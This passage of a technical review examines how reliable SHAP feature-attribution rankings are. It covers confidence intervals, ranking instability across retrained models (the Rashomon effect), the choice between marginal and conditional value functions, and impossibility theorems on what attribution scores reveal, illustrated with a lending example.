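The mean absolute score, which most SHAP software reports, is harder to handle because the weight γ̂ depends on the slope of the absolute-value function, which is undefined at zero. A feature may well have a score of exactly zero for many people. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| tanh(β|φ|). With β at 10, a score of 0.10 counts as 0.076, and with β at 50 it counts as almost exactly 0.10. A larger β reduces this distortion but magnifies errors in the fitted SHAP function. The proof requires β to grow with the sample size at a rate between two limits, and it needs a more accurate fitted SHAP function than the proof for the mean squared score does.

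If a feature is irrelevant, its estimated standard error shrinks towards zero and the usual normal approximation fails. Setting a minimum standard error keeps the interval valid but makes it wider than necessary for features with little influence.

The method also needs data that overlap with the rows SHAP creates. Mixing features from two people can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. No data can show the average outcome for such a person, so the theory excludes cases where mixing produces impossible rows. This is a serious limitation for datasets with strict relationships between features.

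The paper's experiments test the fitted SHAP function on simulated data with five features. The corrected version's mean squared error fell from 0.681 with 500 training cases to 0.141 with 20,000, while the uncorrected version's fell from 1.745 to 0.288. Part of the difference arose because the uncorrected version split its data between two models, while the corrected one used all the data for both. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction also helped consistently when both versions used the data in the same way.

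The experiment did not test how often the confidence intervals contain the true value. The theory for mean squared SHAP requires the typical error to fall by more than a factor of about 2.5 when there is 40 times as much data, but in the experiment it fell by a factor of about 2.2. Six repetitions are too few to show that the condition fails, but the result gives little assurance that 20,000 cases are enough.

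Each interval also covers only one feature. Certifying a ranking requires comparing the features directly and correcting for the number of comparisons. Even then, the intervals estimate SHAP scores, not causal effects.

### Stable coefficients and a poor fit

A summary of a model can also be poor even when its confidence intervals are narrow. *φ-test* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), later revised as *φ-Table*, takes the top features from a global SHAP ranking and fits a linear model to the black-box model's predictions. The revised version reports each feature's coefficient with a confidence interval, and how much of the variation in the predictions the linear model explains. It also resamples the explained cases to measure how much the coefficients change.

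On the bicycle-hire data, the linear model explained only 40% of the variation in a random forest's predictions, but its coefficients changed by about 13% of their overall size between resamples. On California house prices, it explained 78% and the coefficients changed by about 65%. These figures measure the stability of the linear coefficients, and the SHAP ranking could be more or less stable.

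Kim and colleagues prove that neither stability nor faithfulness guarantees the other. If a model outputs X + 3X² for a normally distributed feature X, the best-fitting straight line has a well-determined slope of 1 but explains about 5% of the variation in the output. A model that adds two features with a correlation of 0.99 is exactly linear, but a small disturbance in the data can change the two coefficients by 100 times as much.

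The intervals treat the selected features as fixed, so they don't account for the chance that another sample would rank different features at the top. In a test with generated outcomes, the intervals contained the known target coefficients at least 97% of the time on six datasets but only 75% of the time on California house prices.

### The guarantees side by side

The table lists what each method treats as random, what it holds fixed and what its result describes. None of these guarantees covers the choice of value function.

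| Guarantee | Treated as random | Held fixed | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and Hooker: certified ranking or top-K set | The explainer's sampling | One case, the model, the value function and the background | The order of the exact scores, or which K are highest |
| Kariyappa and colleagues: top K within a tolerance | The explainer's sampling | One case, the model, the value function and the background | A top-K set in which any misplaced score is within ε of the cut-off |
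| Benjamini–Hochberg correction across certificates | The explainer's sampling for every case | The list of cases, the model, the value function and the background | The expected share of false certificates among those issued |
| Neuhof and Benjamini: intervals for ranks | Which cases the user explains | The model, the value function and the background, with exact local scores | Each feature's global rank in the population |
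| Whitehouse and colleagues: intervals for global scores | The sampled cases and their outcomes | The value function and the population, but no particular model | Mean absolute or mean squared SHAP of the true relationship |
| Kim and colleagues: intervals for linear coefficients | Which cases the user explains | The model and the selected features | The best linear summary of the model's predictions |

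## Rankings from retrained models

Most of the guarantees in the last table assume a fixed model, but a lender, for example, may refit its credit model every quarter on newer loans. Each new model has its own exact scores, so a certificate for the old model doesn't apply to the new one.

### Equally accurate models that use different features

Many models can fit the same data about equally well and still differ in how they use the features. The statistician Leo Breiman described this problem in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error form the Rashomon set.

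Correlated features make this set wide. Suppose a lender's data include two measures of earnings, salary and bank deposits, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The best linear model gives each a weight of 0.5. Model A gives salary 0.8 and deposits 0.2, and model B does the reverse. Global SHAP scores for these models are proportional to the weights, so A ranks salary first by a factor of four and B ranks deposits first by the same factor. Each model's mean squared error exceeds the best model's by 0.3² × 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.98 the increase is 0.0036, which is negligible if the unpredictable part of the outcome has a variance of 1. With uncorrelated features it would be 0.18, fifty times as much, and a reasonable amount of training data would rule out both models.

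The model the lender gets then depends largely on chance. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Once the first trees have split on salary, adding deposits does little to reduce the remaining error, so salary stays ahead in the ranking. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes this effect. The random draw of training rows alone can determine which feature is used first. A random forest trains its trees separately, so importance tends to even out between the two features as the number of trees grows.

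A neural network's random starting weights have a similar influence. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared two networks' explanations only where both predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally gave the least overlap in the top features. It also tended to leave the fewest networks close to the best accuracy, so a small Rashomon set does not mean its members agree. The study used gradient-based and occlusion methods, not SHAP, but the disagreement comes from the networks and would probably appear with SHAP too.

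### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Their definitions are:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever that model's own score for j is higher.
- It is stable if it is one fixed order, the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with efficiency, which some papers also call completeness.)

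The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model scores j higher and another scores k higher.

In the proof, a complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps this order for every model, including the one that scores k higher, so it is unfaithful to that model. If the ranking instead places k above j, it is unfaithful to the model that scores j higher.

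The result follows almost entirely from the definitions. One fixed order cannot agree with two models that rank the features differently. Caraker and colleagues themselves describe their version as "trivially impossible" in an appendix that compares their result with Arrow's theorem on voting. They see their contribution as the choice of concepts and the account of what remains achievable.

All three words have narrower meanings than a reader might expect. An exact SHAP ranking always counts as faithful here, even if its scores describe the model's behaviour poorly. Stability allows no exceptions, so a single model in a thousand that ranks the features differently violates it. The theorem does not rule out getting the same top three features in 95% of retrainings, which may be enough for some users. A swap between features scoring 0.51 and 0.49 also counts as much as one between features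 scoring 0.8 and 0.2.

If two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each ranks above the other in half of the retrained models, so any fixed order contradicts half of them. Real features are rarely interchangeable, so a fixed order can agree with most models. For example, if salary ranks first in 90% of retrained models, putting it first is right for all but 10%.

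Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as one way to escape the theorem, but two uncorrelated features with equal effects would also swap places as the training sample changed. Correlation matters because it makes the swings larger. In a linear model with n training cases and noise variance σ², the estimated difference between two weights has a variance of at least

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

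Raising the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.98 multiplies the variance of the estimated gap between them by 50, so its standard deviation grows about sevenfold. The true gap then has to be about seven times as large for the ranking to be equally stable.

### What the proof checker verified

Caraker and colleagues checked their framework in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The core theorem uses no axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property. This check confirms that the conclusion follows from the property, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular dataset and training procedure have it.

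Other results depend on some or all of 16 axioms about how boosted trees behave. The gradient boosting version of the theorem uses four, and a formula for how unequally two correlated features share the credit uses nine. Only the convergence of the proposed remedy and a bound on the number of models needed to test stability require all 16. Checking the axioms in Lean also revealed two contradictions in the original set that informal review had missed.

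The formula for shared credit shows the difference between a valid proof and an accurate prediction. It says that the feature used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the score of the other. This follows if the first feature takes up the whole of the shared signal and scores are proportional to the number of splits. The table compares the predicted ratio with the ratio of split counts in simulations with 30 seeds:

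| Correlation | Predicted ratio | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

Caraker and colleagues call their bounds order-of-magnitude predictions. At a correlation of 0.95, the prediction is about five times too high for trees of depth 6 and nearly eight times too high for depth 3. A correction factor improves the fit for trees with a single split. These errors do not affect the core theorem.

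### How often the order changes

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets using XGBoost, a gradient-boosting package. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they calculated a flip rate, the share of models that rank the pair in the less common order, which can be at most 50%. They counted a dataset as unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

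The 68% is the share of datasets in which at least one pair of features counts as unstable, although the paper's introduction presents it as the share in which the most important feature changes. The pair can be anywhere in the ranking, even if neither feature matters much, and datasets with more features have more pairs that could qualify. Caraker and colleagues also describe 68% as a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But the test can also count too many pairs. By their own calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% passes the threshold 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 50 such pairs and they behaved independently, it would have a 98% chance of counting as unstable.

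The results for individual pairs are more informative. A well-known breast-cancer dataset has 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 samples, many of them different measures of size. Over 50 models, four pairs had these flip rates ("worst" denotes the largest values in a sample):

| Pair | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
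| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

For the first pair, a ranking of perimeter above area based on one trained model would reflect little more than the random seed.

High correlation alone does not produce flips. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because their importance differs. In Lending Club loan data, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found no instability, because age was about three times as important. How large the difference in importance must be to prevent flips is unclear. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, one of their simulations gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

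The breast-cancer figures also reflect the choice of data, not only the randomness of training, because each seed changed which samples the model learned from and which ones the explanation covered. When Caraker and colleagues fixed both and varied only the rows that XGBoost draws at random for each tree, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

That row sampling has to be switched on. With neither row nor feature sampling, all 50 models gave identical rankings whatever the seed. The paper gives XGBoost's default as 80% of rows, but the package uses every row unless the user changes the setting. The paper's sample code changes only the seed, so running it as printed would train 25 identical models and show no instability.

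### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, averages global SHAP scores over models trained with different seeds, and should use at least 25 models. It reports two features as tied if their averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* describes a fuller version that also varies the training settings, but changing the seed is enough for stability alone.

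In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling the explanation of a single model left the rate at 18.8%, because the variation came from training.

Close pairs need many more models. To bring the flip rate of the averages down to 5%, the number required is

$$M \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

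where Δ is the true gap between two features' scores and σ is now the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. Worst perimeter and worst area have average scores of 0.940 and 0.901, a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120 models. With 25, the order of the averages still changed in 29.8% of comparisons. The paper reports no changes at all with 50, but it had only 50 models, so there was only one average to compute. By its own formula the flip rate at that size should be about 14%.

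Two interchangeable features will almost always get slightly different averages, and which one ranks higher is random. They count as tied only when the gap between their averages fails the test. As with explainer noise, a gap that fails the test may still be real.

A gap between two features can pass the test even when single models often disagree about their order, because the test compares averages. Caraker and colleagues treat a Z above 1.96, where Z is the gap divided by its standard error, as a sign that the order is stable, with a flip rate of about 2.5% or less. But their own formula puts the flip rate of single models at Φ(−Z/√M), where M is the number of models. At a Z of 1.96, that is 19% for five models and 35% for 25. A flip rate of 5% or less requires a Z of about 3.7 with five models and 8.2 with 25. Their other check needs only one model and compares how often its trees split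 on each feature. It caught only 27% of the unstable pairs in the breast-cancer data, so passing it is weak evidence of stability.

### What an averaged ranking explains

An averaged ranking describes how much models from the same training procedure use each feature on average. An individual model may have different scores. For example, averaging models A and B ties salary and deposits at 0.5, although A gives salary four times the weight of deposits. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this, and for debugging a deployed model they advise reporting its own SHAP scores next to the average, with a warning about instability.

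A lender could also remove the mismatch by deploying the average of the retrained models. Shapley values are linear, so if the credit score is the average output of 25 models, its SHAP scores for an applicant are the averages of the 25 models' SHAP scores, as long as all of them use the same background data. This works for signed local scores, but DASH averages absolute values, which gives a different magnitude whenever a feature's scores differ in sign across models. The lender would also have to run 25 models for every application.

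Reporting correlated features as a group takes less computation. Salary and deposits together get 1.0 in both model A and model B, so the total stays the same after retraining and still describes the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues also recommend group totals, though they calculate them from averaged scores. The theorem does not rule out group totals because they do not rank the features within a group. However, someone has to decide where a group ends, and a cut-off such as a correlation of 0.5 is a convention. Dropping one of the two features would settle the order, but it changes the model and may lose useful information.

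### Retraining compared with rerunning the explainer

Hwang and colleagues compared disagreement from retraining the model with disagreement from rerunning the explainer. They used five training seeds with the explainer's settings fixed, then five explainer seeds with the model fixed. Retraining generally caused the larger differences in individual explanations on the two small datasets (German Credit and Diabetes), and rerunning the explainer did on the two large ones (ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit). Some models were exceptions, but the pattern is as one would expect if more data leave less room for models to differ. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two sources of disagreement, because the training seed also controlled model selection and KernelSHAP's faulty seed setting probably left some explainer noise in the retraining results.

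Caraker and colleagues found the same pattern on the small breast-cancer dataset, using neural networks and global scores. When they reran KernelSHAP 20 times on one network with new background rows, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks.

### How much agreement to expect

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief show that how stable feature rankings appear depends on how agreement is measured. They trained six models to predict whether shipments of medical supplies went by air or by surface, using 5,964 records with 47 features. They repeated the training 100 times, each time with a new split of the data, and calculated SHAP rankings for the first 20 repetitions. The correlation between the rankings from two repetitions (1 means identical) averaged 0.92 for the linear model and 0.76 to 0.79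 for the two tree-based models.

For the top five features, the order of the models reversed. The two tree-based models had average overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80, where 1 means the same five features and 0.67 means four in common. The smallest neural network averaged only 0.38, or fewer than three features in common. The tree-based models had lower correlations because many of their features had importance near zero, and the order of those features hardly matters.

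Changing the type of model made more difference. After averaging over the repetitions, the top-five lists of two models had a mean overlap of 0.44, about three features in common, and the least similar pair shared only one. The correlations over all 47 features were still between 0.83 and 0.98, because most features had little importance in every model.

The models were not equally accurate, so their disagreement is not purely a Rashomon effect. Accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%, and the random forest beat every linear and neural model by a statistically clear margin. The two tree-based models and the largest network relied mainly on quantity, price, weight and value, while the less accurate models relied more on the destination country. A lender or shipper that kept only the best models would see less disagreement than one would expect from the figure of 0.44.

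Rankings can also be highly reproducible. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted goal differences from 17 counts of events such as passes, shots and saves, using 5,396 matches from the top European leagues. Over five seeds, the average correlation between SHAP rankings was 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network. The seeds apparently did not change how the data were split, which makes agreement easier than in the freight study. XGBoost had the same test error to three decimals for every seed, as one would expect with row sampling off.

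They then explained the same models' predictions for 17 university matches in Taiwan, without retraining. The reproducibility of the forest's rankings stayed at 0.988, but the network's fell to 0.231. Tsai and colleagues suggest that university football has no settled hierarchy of performance factors. But the rankings describe the models, and the forest's were as reproducible as before. More likely, training on professional matches constrained the networks only on similar matches, so they could agree on those and still differ on university matches. Seventeen matches are too few to be sure. Still, a lender that finds rankings reproducible for typical applicants should not assume the same for unusual ones.

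### Who needs the ranking to survive retraining

Someone who wants to know why a model produced a certain output needs that model's scores. If a hospital's model relies on patient ID numbers, the developer has to fix it, even if training with nine other seeds would have produced sound models. A ranking that shows no reliance on ID numbers clears the deployed model, but the numbers are still in the training data and the next model may rely on them. The developer therefore has to look at several models before approving the training procedure.

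Alice needs to know why the current model refused her, but if she spends a year improving her application, a newer model will probably judge it. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications by Caraker and colleagues, with five correlated kinds of income and 25 models, the top-ranked feature differed between models for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. That swap would matter little to an applicant who raised total income, but it might hurt one who gave up a bonus for a higher salary. Advice for a future application is safer if it is based on features or groups of features that rank first in several retrained models. Balfaqih and Arief similarly advise shippers to act on features that rank first in every candidate model, and to treat a feature that ranks first in only one as a hypothesis to check.

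Averaging over models best suits the scientist looking for disease genes. The scientist should resample the patients as well as change the seed, because models trained on the same dataset would all share its chance patterns.

A lender that compares feature rankings between quarters to see whether its borrowers have changed needs to know how much the rankings vary by chance. It can train several models on the same quarter's data and compare their top-five lists. If those lists often differ by two features, a two-feature change between quarters is no evidence that the borrowers have changed.

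## What an exact score says about the model

Suppose a lender keeps one model and calculates every score exactly, so neither sampling noise nor retraining can change a ranking. The lender no longer needs certificates, but the scores still depend on the value function it chooses, and a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct score.

### Two exact rankings of one prediction

Suppose a model simply outputs its first feature, x₁, and a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁ in the data. Both features average 0 and equal 1 in the case being explained. The model outputs 1 for this case and 0 on average, so the scores have to add up to 1.

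The marginal value function fills in unknown features from background rows, ignoring the values of the known ones. When only x₂ is known, x₁ comes from the background and averages 0, so x₂ adds nothing. The scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

The conditional value function averages the model's output only over cases that share the known values. Every case with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so x₂ alone is enough to predict an output of 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores ½.

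In symbols, f is the model, x is the case at hand and X is a random case from the data. The subscript S marks the known features and S̄ the unknown ones:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Some papers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. The two are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

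Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal one as an easier approximation. Whitehouse and colleagues note that the marginal version has since become dominant in research and in the most widely used software.

### Describing the model or describing the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal version was the right one all along. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes the features in the outside world. To find an input's effect, one should set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they usually are, as the marginal version does. They therefore regard trying to approximate the conditional version more closely as a step backwards.

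The ½ for x₂ is consistent with the rule that a player who contributes nothing to the value function has a Shapley value of zero. The feature x₂ contributes to the conditional value function because it carries information about x₁. With this value function, a nonzero Shapley value therefore doesn't show that the model uses x₂.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave nonzero scores to the other seven. If one of those seven were a patient's sex, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model discriminated directly.

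Conditional scores are also hard to calculate from real data. If no other applicant has an income of exactly 31,417, that number identifies the applicant and gives the exact prediction. When every feature value is unique, the first feature in any order gets all the credit, so all features get the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements in the diabetes data produced this result. Analysts can avoid it by averaging over similar values or by assuming a distribution for the features, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the amount of averaging changed the scores, and they saw no clear way to choose it. A conditional score is therefore exact only for an estimated distribution.

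The main argument for the conditional version is that the marginal one runs the model on rows that cannot occur. In the example, the marginal version combines x₁ = 1 with other values of x₂, although the two are always equal. A model that outputs x₂ instead of x₁ would make the same prediction for every real case, yet its marginal scores would be 0 and 1, while its conditional scores would still be ½ each.

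Conditional scores therefore change less under retraining. The two credit models weight salary and bank deposits 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.8. If the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and a correlation of 0.98, an applicant with both features at 1 gets marginal scores equal to the weights. The conditional scores are about 0.51 for salary and 0.49 for deposits under the first model, and the reverse under the second. The order still flips, but the conditional scores show that the two features are nearly tied.

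The drawback is that conditional scores depend on columns the model doesn't use. If the data contained a third copy of x₁, each of the three features would score ⅓. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index, which the model did not use, in the conditional explanation, it received credit and the other features' scores fell. They suggest this could help audits, because such credit can reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a feature the developer deliberately left out, but they acknowledge that an auditor could simply check the correlations.

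Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They tested this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features with each version, then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest ranked. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than following the other.

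That result was certain in advance. In a linear model, the marginal score of a feature is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where β is the feature's weight and μ its average. This is exactly how much the output changes when the average replaces the feature's value, so no other ranking could have done better. The experiment illustrates what marginal scores measure, but it provides no independent evidence that they help applicants.

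The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes and fitted a lasso model. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. The lasso tends to select only one gene from a correlated group, and conditional scores give some of the credit to the others. Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. Marginal scores then spread the credit too, so a scientist can get much of the benefit by choosing a different model.

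The marginal version is the better choice for Alice because she needs to know what the lender's model did with her application. But it treats each input as if it could change alone, whereas a higher income might also reduce her debt. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a value function that includes these effects. In the two-feature example, x₂ would score ½ if it caused x₁ in the real world and 0 if x₁ caused x₂. To use this function, the lender would need to know which features influence which others, and it often won't have that information.

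### Choosing the comparison

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a simpler value function, Baseline Shapley, which fills in the unknown features from one chosen row. A lender could choose a comparison applicant of Alice's own age. Age would then score zero, and the explanation would cover only features she might be able to change. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a list of conditions on the model itself, including that unused features score zero. Averaging it over many background rows gives the marginal version, which keeps this property and most of the others.

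They also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's claim that only the Shapley value meets their three conditions. In the earlier loan example, always adding income first would give income 0.20 and debt 0.30. These scores add up to the correct total, and the method meets the other two conditions, but it reverses the Shapley ranking. Ruling it out requires a fourth condition, symmetry, which says that two features that contribute equally in every combination must get equal scores.

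### A high score for a feature that changes nothing nearby

When features are independent, the choice of value function makes no difference, but a score can still mislead. Suppose a model outputs x₂ + 4 when x₁ exceeds 0.2 and x₂ otherwise. The features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the input being explained has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.6.

The x₁ part of the output is 4 and averages 3.2, because x₁ exceeds 0.2 in 80% of cases. The score for x₁ is therefore 0.8. The x₂ part is 0.6 and averages 0.5, so the score for x₂ is 0.1. The two scores add up to 0.9, the difference between the output, 4.6, and the average, 3.7.

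Raising or lowering x₁ by 0.1 does not change the output, while the same change to x₂ moves it by 0.1. The ranking is therefore reversed for small changes, although a reader would naturally conclude from the scores that x₁ matters eight times as much as x₂.

The score of 0.8 still correctly explains why this case's output is above average. A fifth of all cases lose 4 points because their x₁ is too low, and this one does not. But the score does not show how a small change in x₁ would affect the output, which is what an applicant hoping to improve a credit score wants to know.

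### When scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every attribution method that has both efficiency and linearity. They studied counterfactual behaviour, meaning how the output changes when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its current value. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function and background values.

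Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the case. Conditional SHAP lacks linearity when features are correlated, as the ½ for the unused x₂ shows, so the theorem does not cover it then.

The theorem also requires that the background include some values of the feature outside the chosen distance, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

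Under these conditions, any local behaviour can occur with any score. In the example above, the score of x₁ is its current contribution to the output minus its average contribution, so changing the model far from the case changes the score without affecting the model's behaviour nearby. The table shows five versions of the x₁ part, each equal to 4 at the case itself (x₁ = 0.8) and everywhere outside the ranges shown.

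| Value when x₁ is below 0.2 | Value as x₁ goes from 0.7 to 0.9 | Score of x₁ | Effect of raising x₁ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays at 4 | 0.8 | none |
| 0 | rises from 3 to 5 | 0.8 | +1 |
| 0 | falls from 5 to 3 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 4 | stays at 4 | 0 | none |
| 8 | stays at 4 | −0.8 | none |

The top three models behave in opposite ways but have the same score. The models that stay at 4 have three different scores, even though they behave identically near the case.

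Now suppose someone has a rule for telling from the scores whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The rule may be as clever as they like, and may include chance. Its sensitivity is its worst-case probability of being right over all models where the output rises, and its specificity is the same for models where the output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

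If the rule correctly labels every rising model at least 90% of the time, it correctly labels at least one falling model no more than 10% of the time. Ignoring the scores and guessing "rising" 90% of the time does just as well.

The sign of a feature's score does not show how a person should change that feature to get a better outcome, which is the question of recourse. For example, a positive score for income does not imply that more income would raise the model's output.

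The same limit applies to finding spurious features, which a model should ignore. A developer may want to know whether a diagnostic model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the watermark, because strong reactions can average out over the background data. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. Scores near zero are not enough to support that conclusion.

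Simply taking the model's slope at the case can do better. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the slope always correctly indicates sensitivity to changes that are small enough. In the original example, the slopes are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which is correct for a change of 0.1. But the slope doesn't show that the output would fall by 4 if x₁ dropped below 0.2.

### How much the theorem rules out

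The theorem concerns the worst case. Scores alone cannot guarantee a correct answer, but they may still be informative about some models. A lender that forces its model's output to rise with income already knows that a higher income helps the applicant. The theorem also assumes that the user sees only the scores for one case. A plot of income's scores over thousands of applicants could reveal the cliff at 0.2 in the example.

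The theorem also does not affect the question SHAP was designed to answer, which is how to divide the difference between a prediction and the average. As stated, the theorem covers models that can be piecewise linear, whereas decision trees have flat steps. This should not reassure lenders that use trees much, because a large tree could closely imitate every row of the table.

To see whether the problem arises outside the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues considered a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable background, the score and the slope had different signs with a probability between 25% and 50%.

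They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each and explaining 20 test cases per network. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the case with that feature's value spread over 10% of its range in either direction, and checked how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images all methods were close to guessing.

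The recourse results are weaker evidence than they look. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted that raising a feature would help if its score was above a threshold. That rule would fail even for a linear model, where the score is β(x − μ). If more income raises the output but the applicant's income is below average, the score is negative. A user who also knew the average could correct for this. In their experiments, Integrated Gradients did better overall when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was the average, which fits this explanation because a feature can never be below its minimum. Still, even with that baseline the results were often close to guessing, and many people do read a positive score as "more is better".

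### Running the model instead

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. If Alice asks whether a smaller loan would have been approved, the lender can run the model with the smaller amount. In the example with the step at 0.2, two extra runs, one for each feature, show that raising x₁ by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged and raising x₂ by 0.1 increases it by 0.1.

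To check a whole range of changes, the user can try random values of the feature and look for any effect on the output. This test never raises a false alarm, because a model that ignores the feature always gives the same output. If the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the feature, the probability of detecting a change of at least ε within a distance δ is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

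after n runs. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same values of L, ε and δ, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. That is practical for one question about one model, but not for every possible group of features. The limit L is also an assumption. The step at 0.2 has no such limit, and a search with too few points could miss a very narrow jump.

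### Features that cannot affect the decision

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang make a more radical criticism based on logic. They call a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

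*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features that can each be 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. For the input where both features are 1, fixing x₁ guarantees the output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

With all four combinations equally likely, the average output is 0.75. The average is 1 when only x₁ is known and 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and the output is 1 when both are known. So x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, and its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. The irrelevant x₂ gets the entire 0.25 difference between the prediction and the average output. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same, so switching between them would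 not help. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models with the same problem.

To find out how common such results are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. They report mainly the share of functions with a problem, which counts a function if even one of its 16 possible inputs has it. Dividing their counts by the total number of inputs gives lower figures:

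| Problem | Share of functions | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
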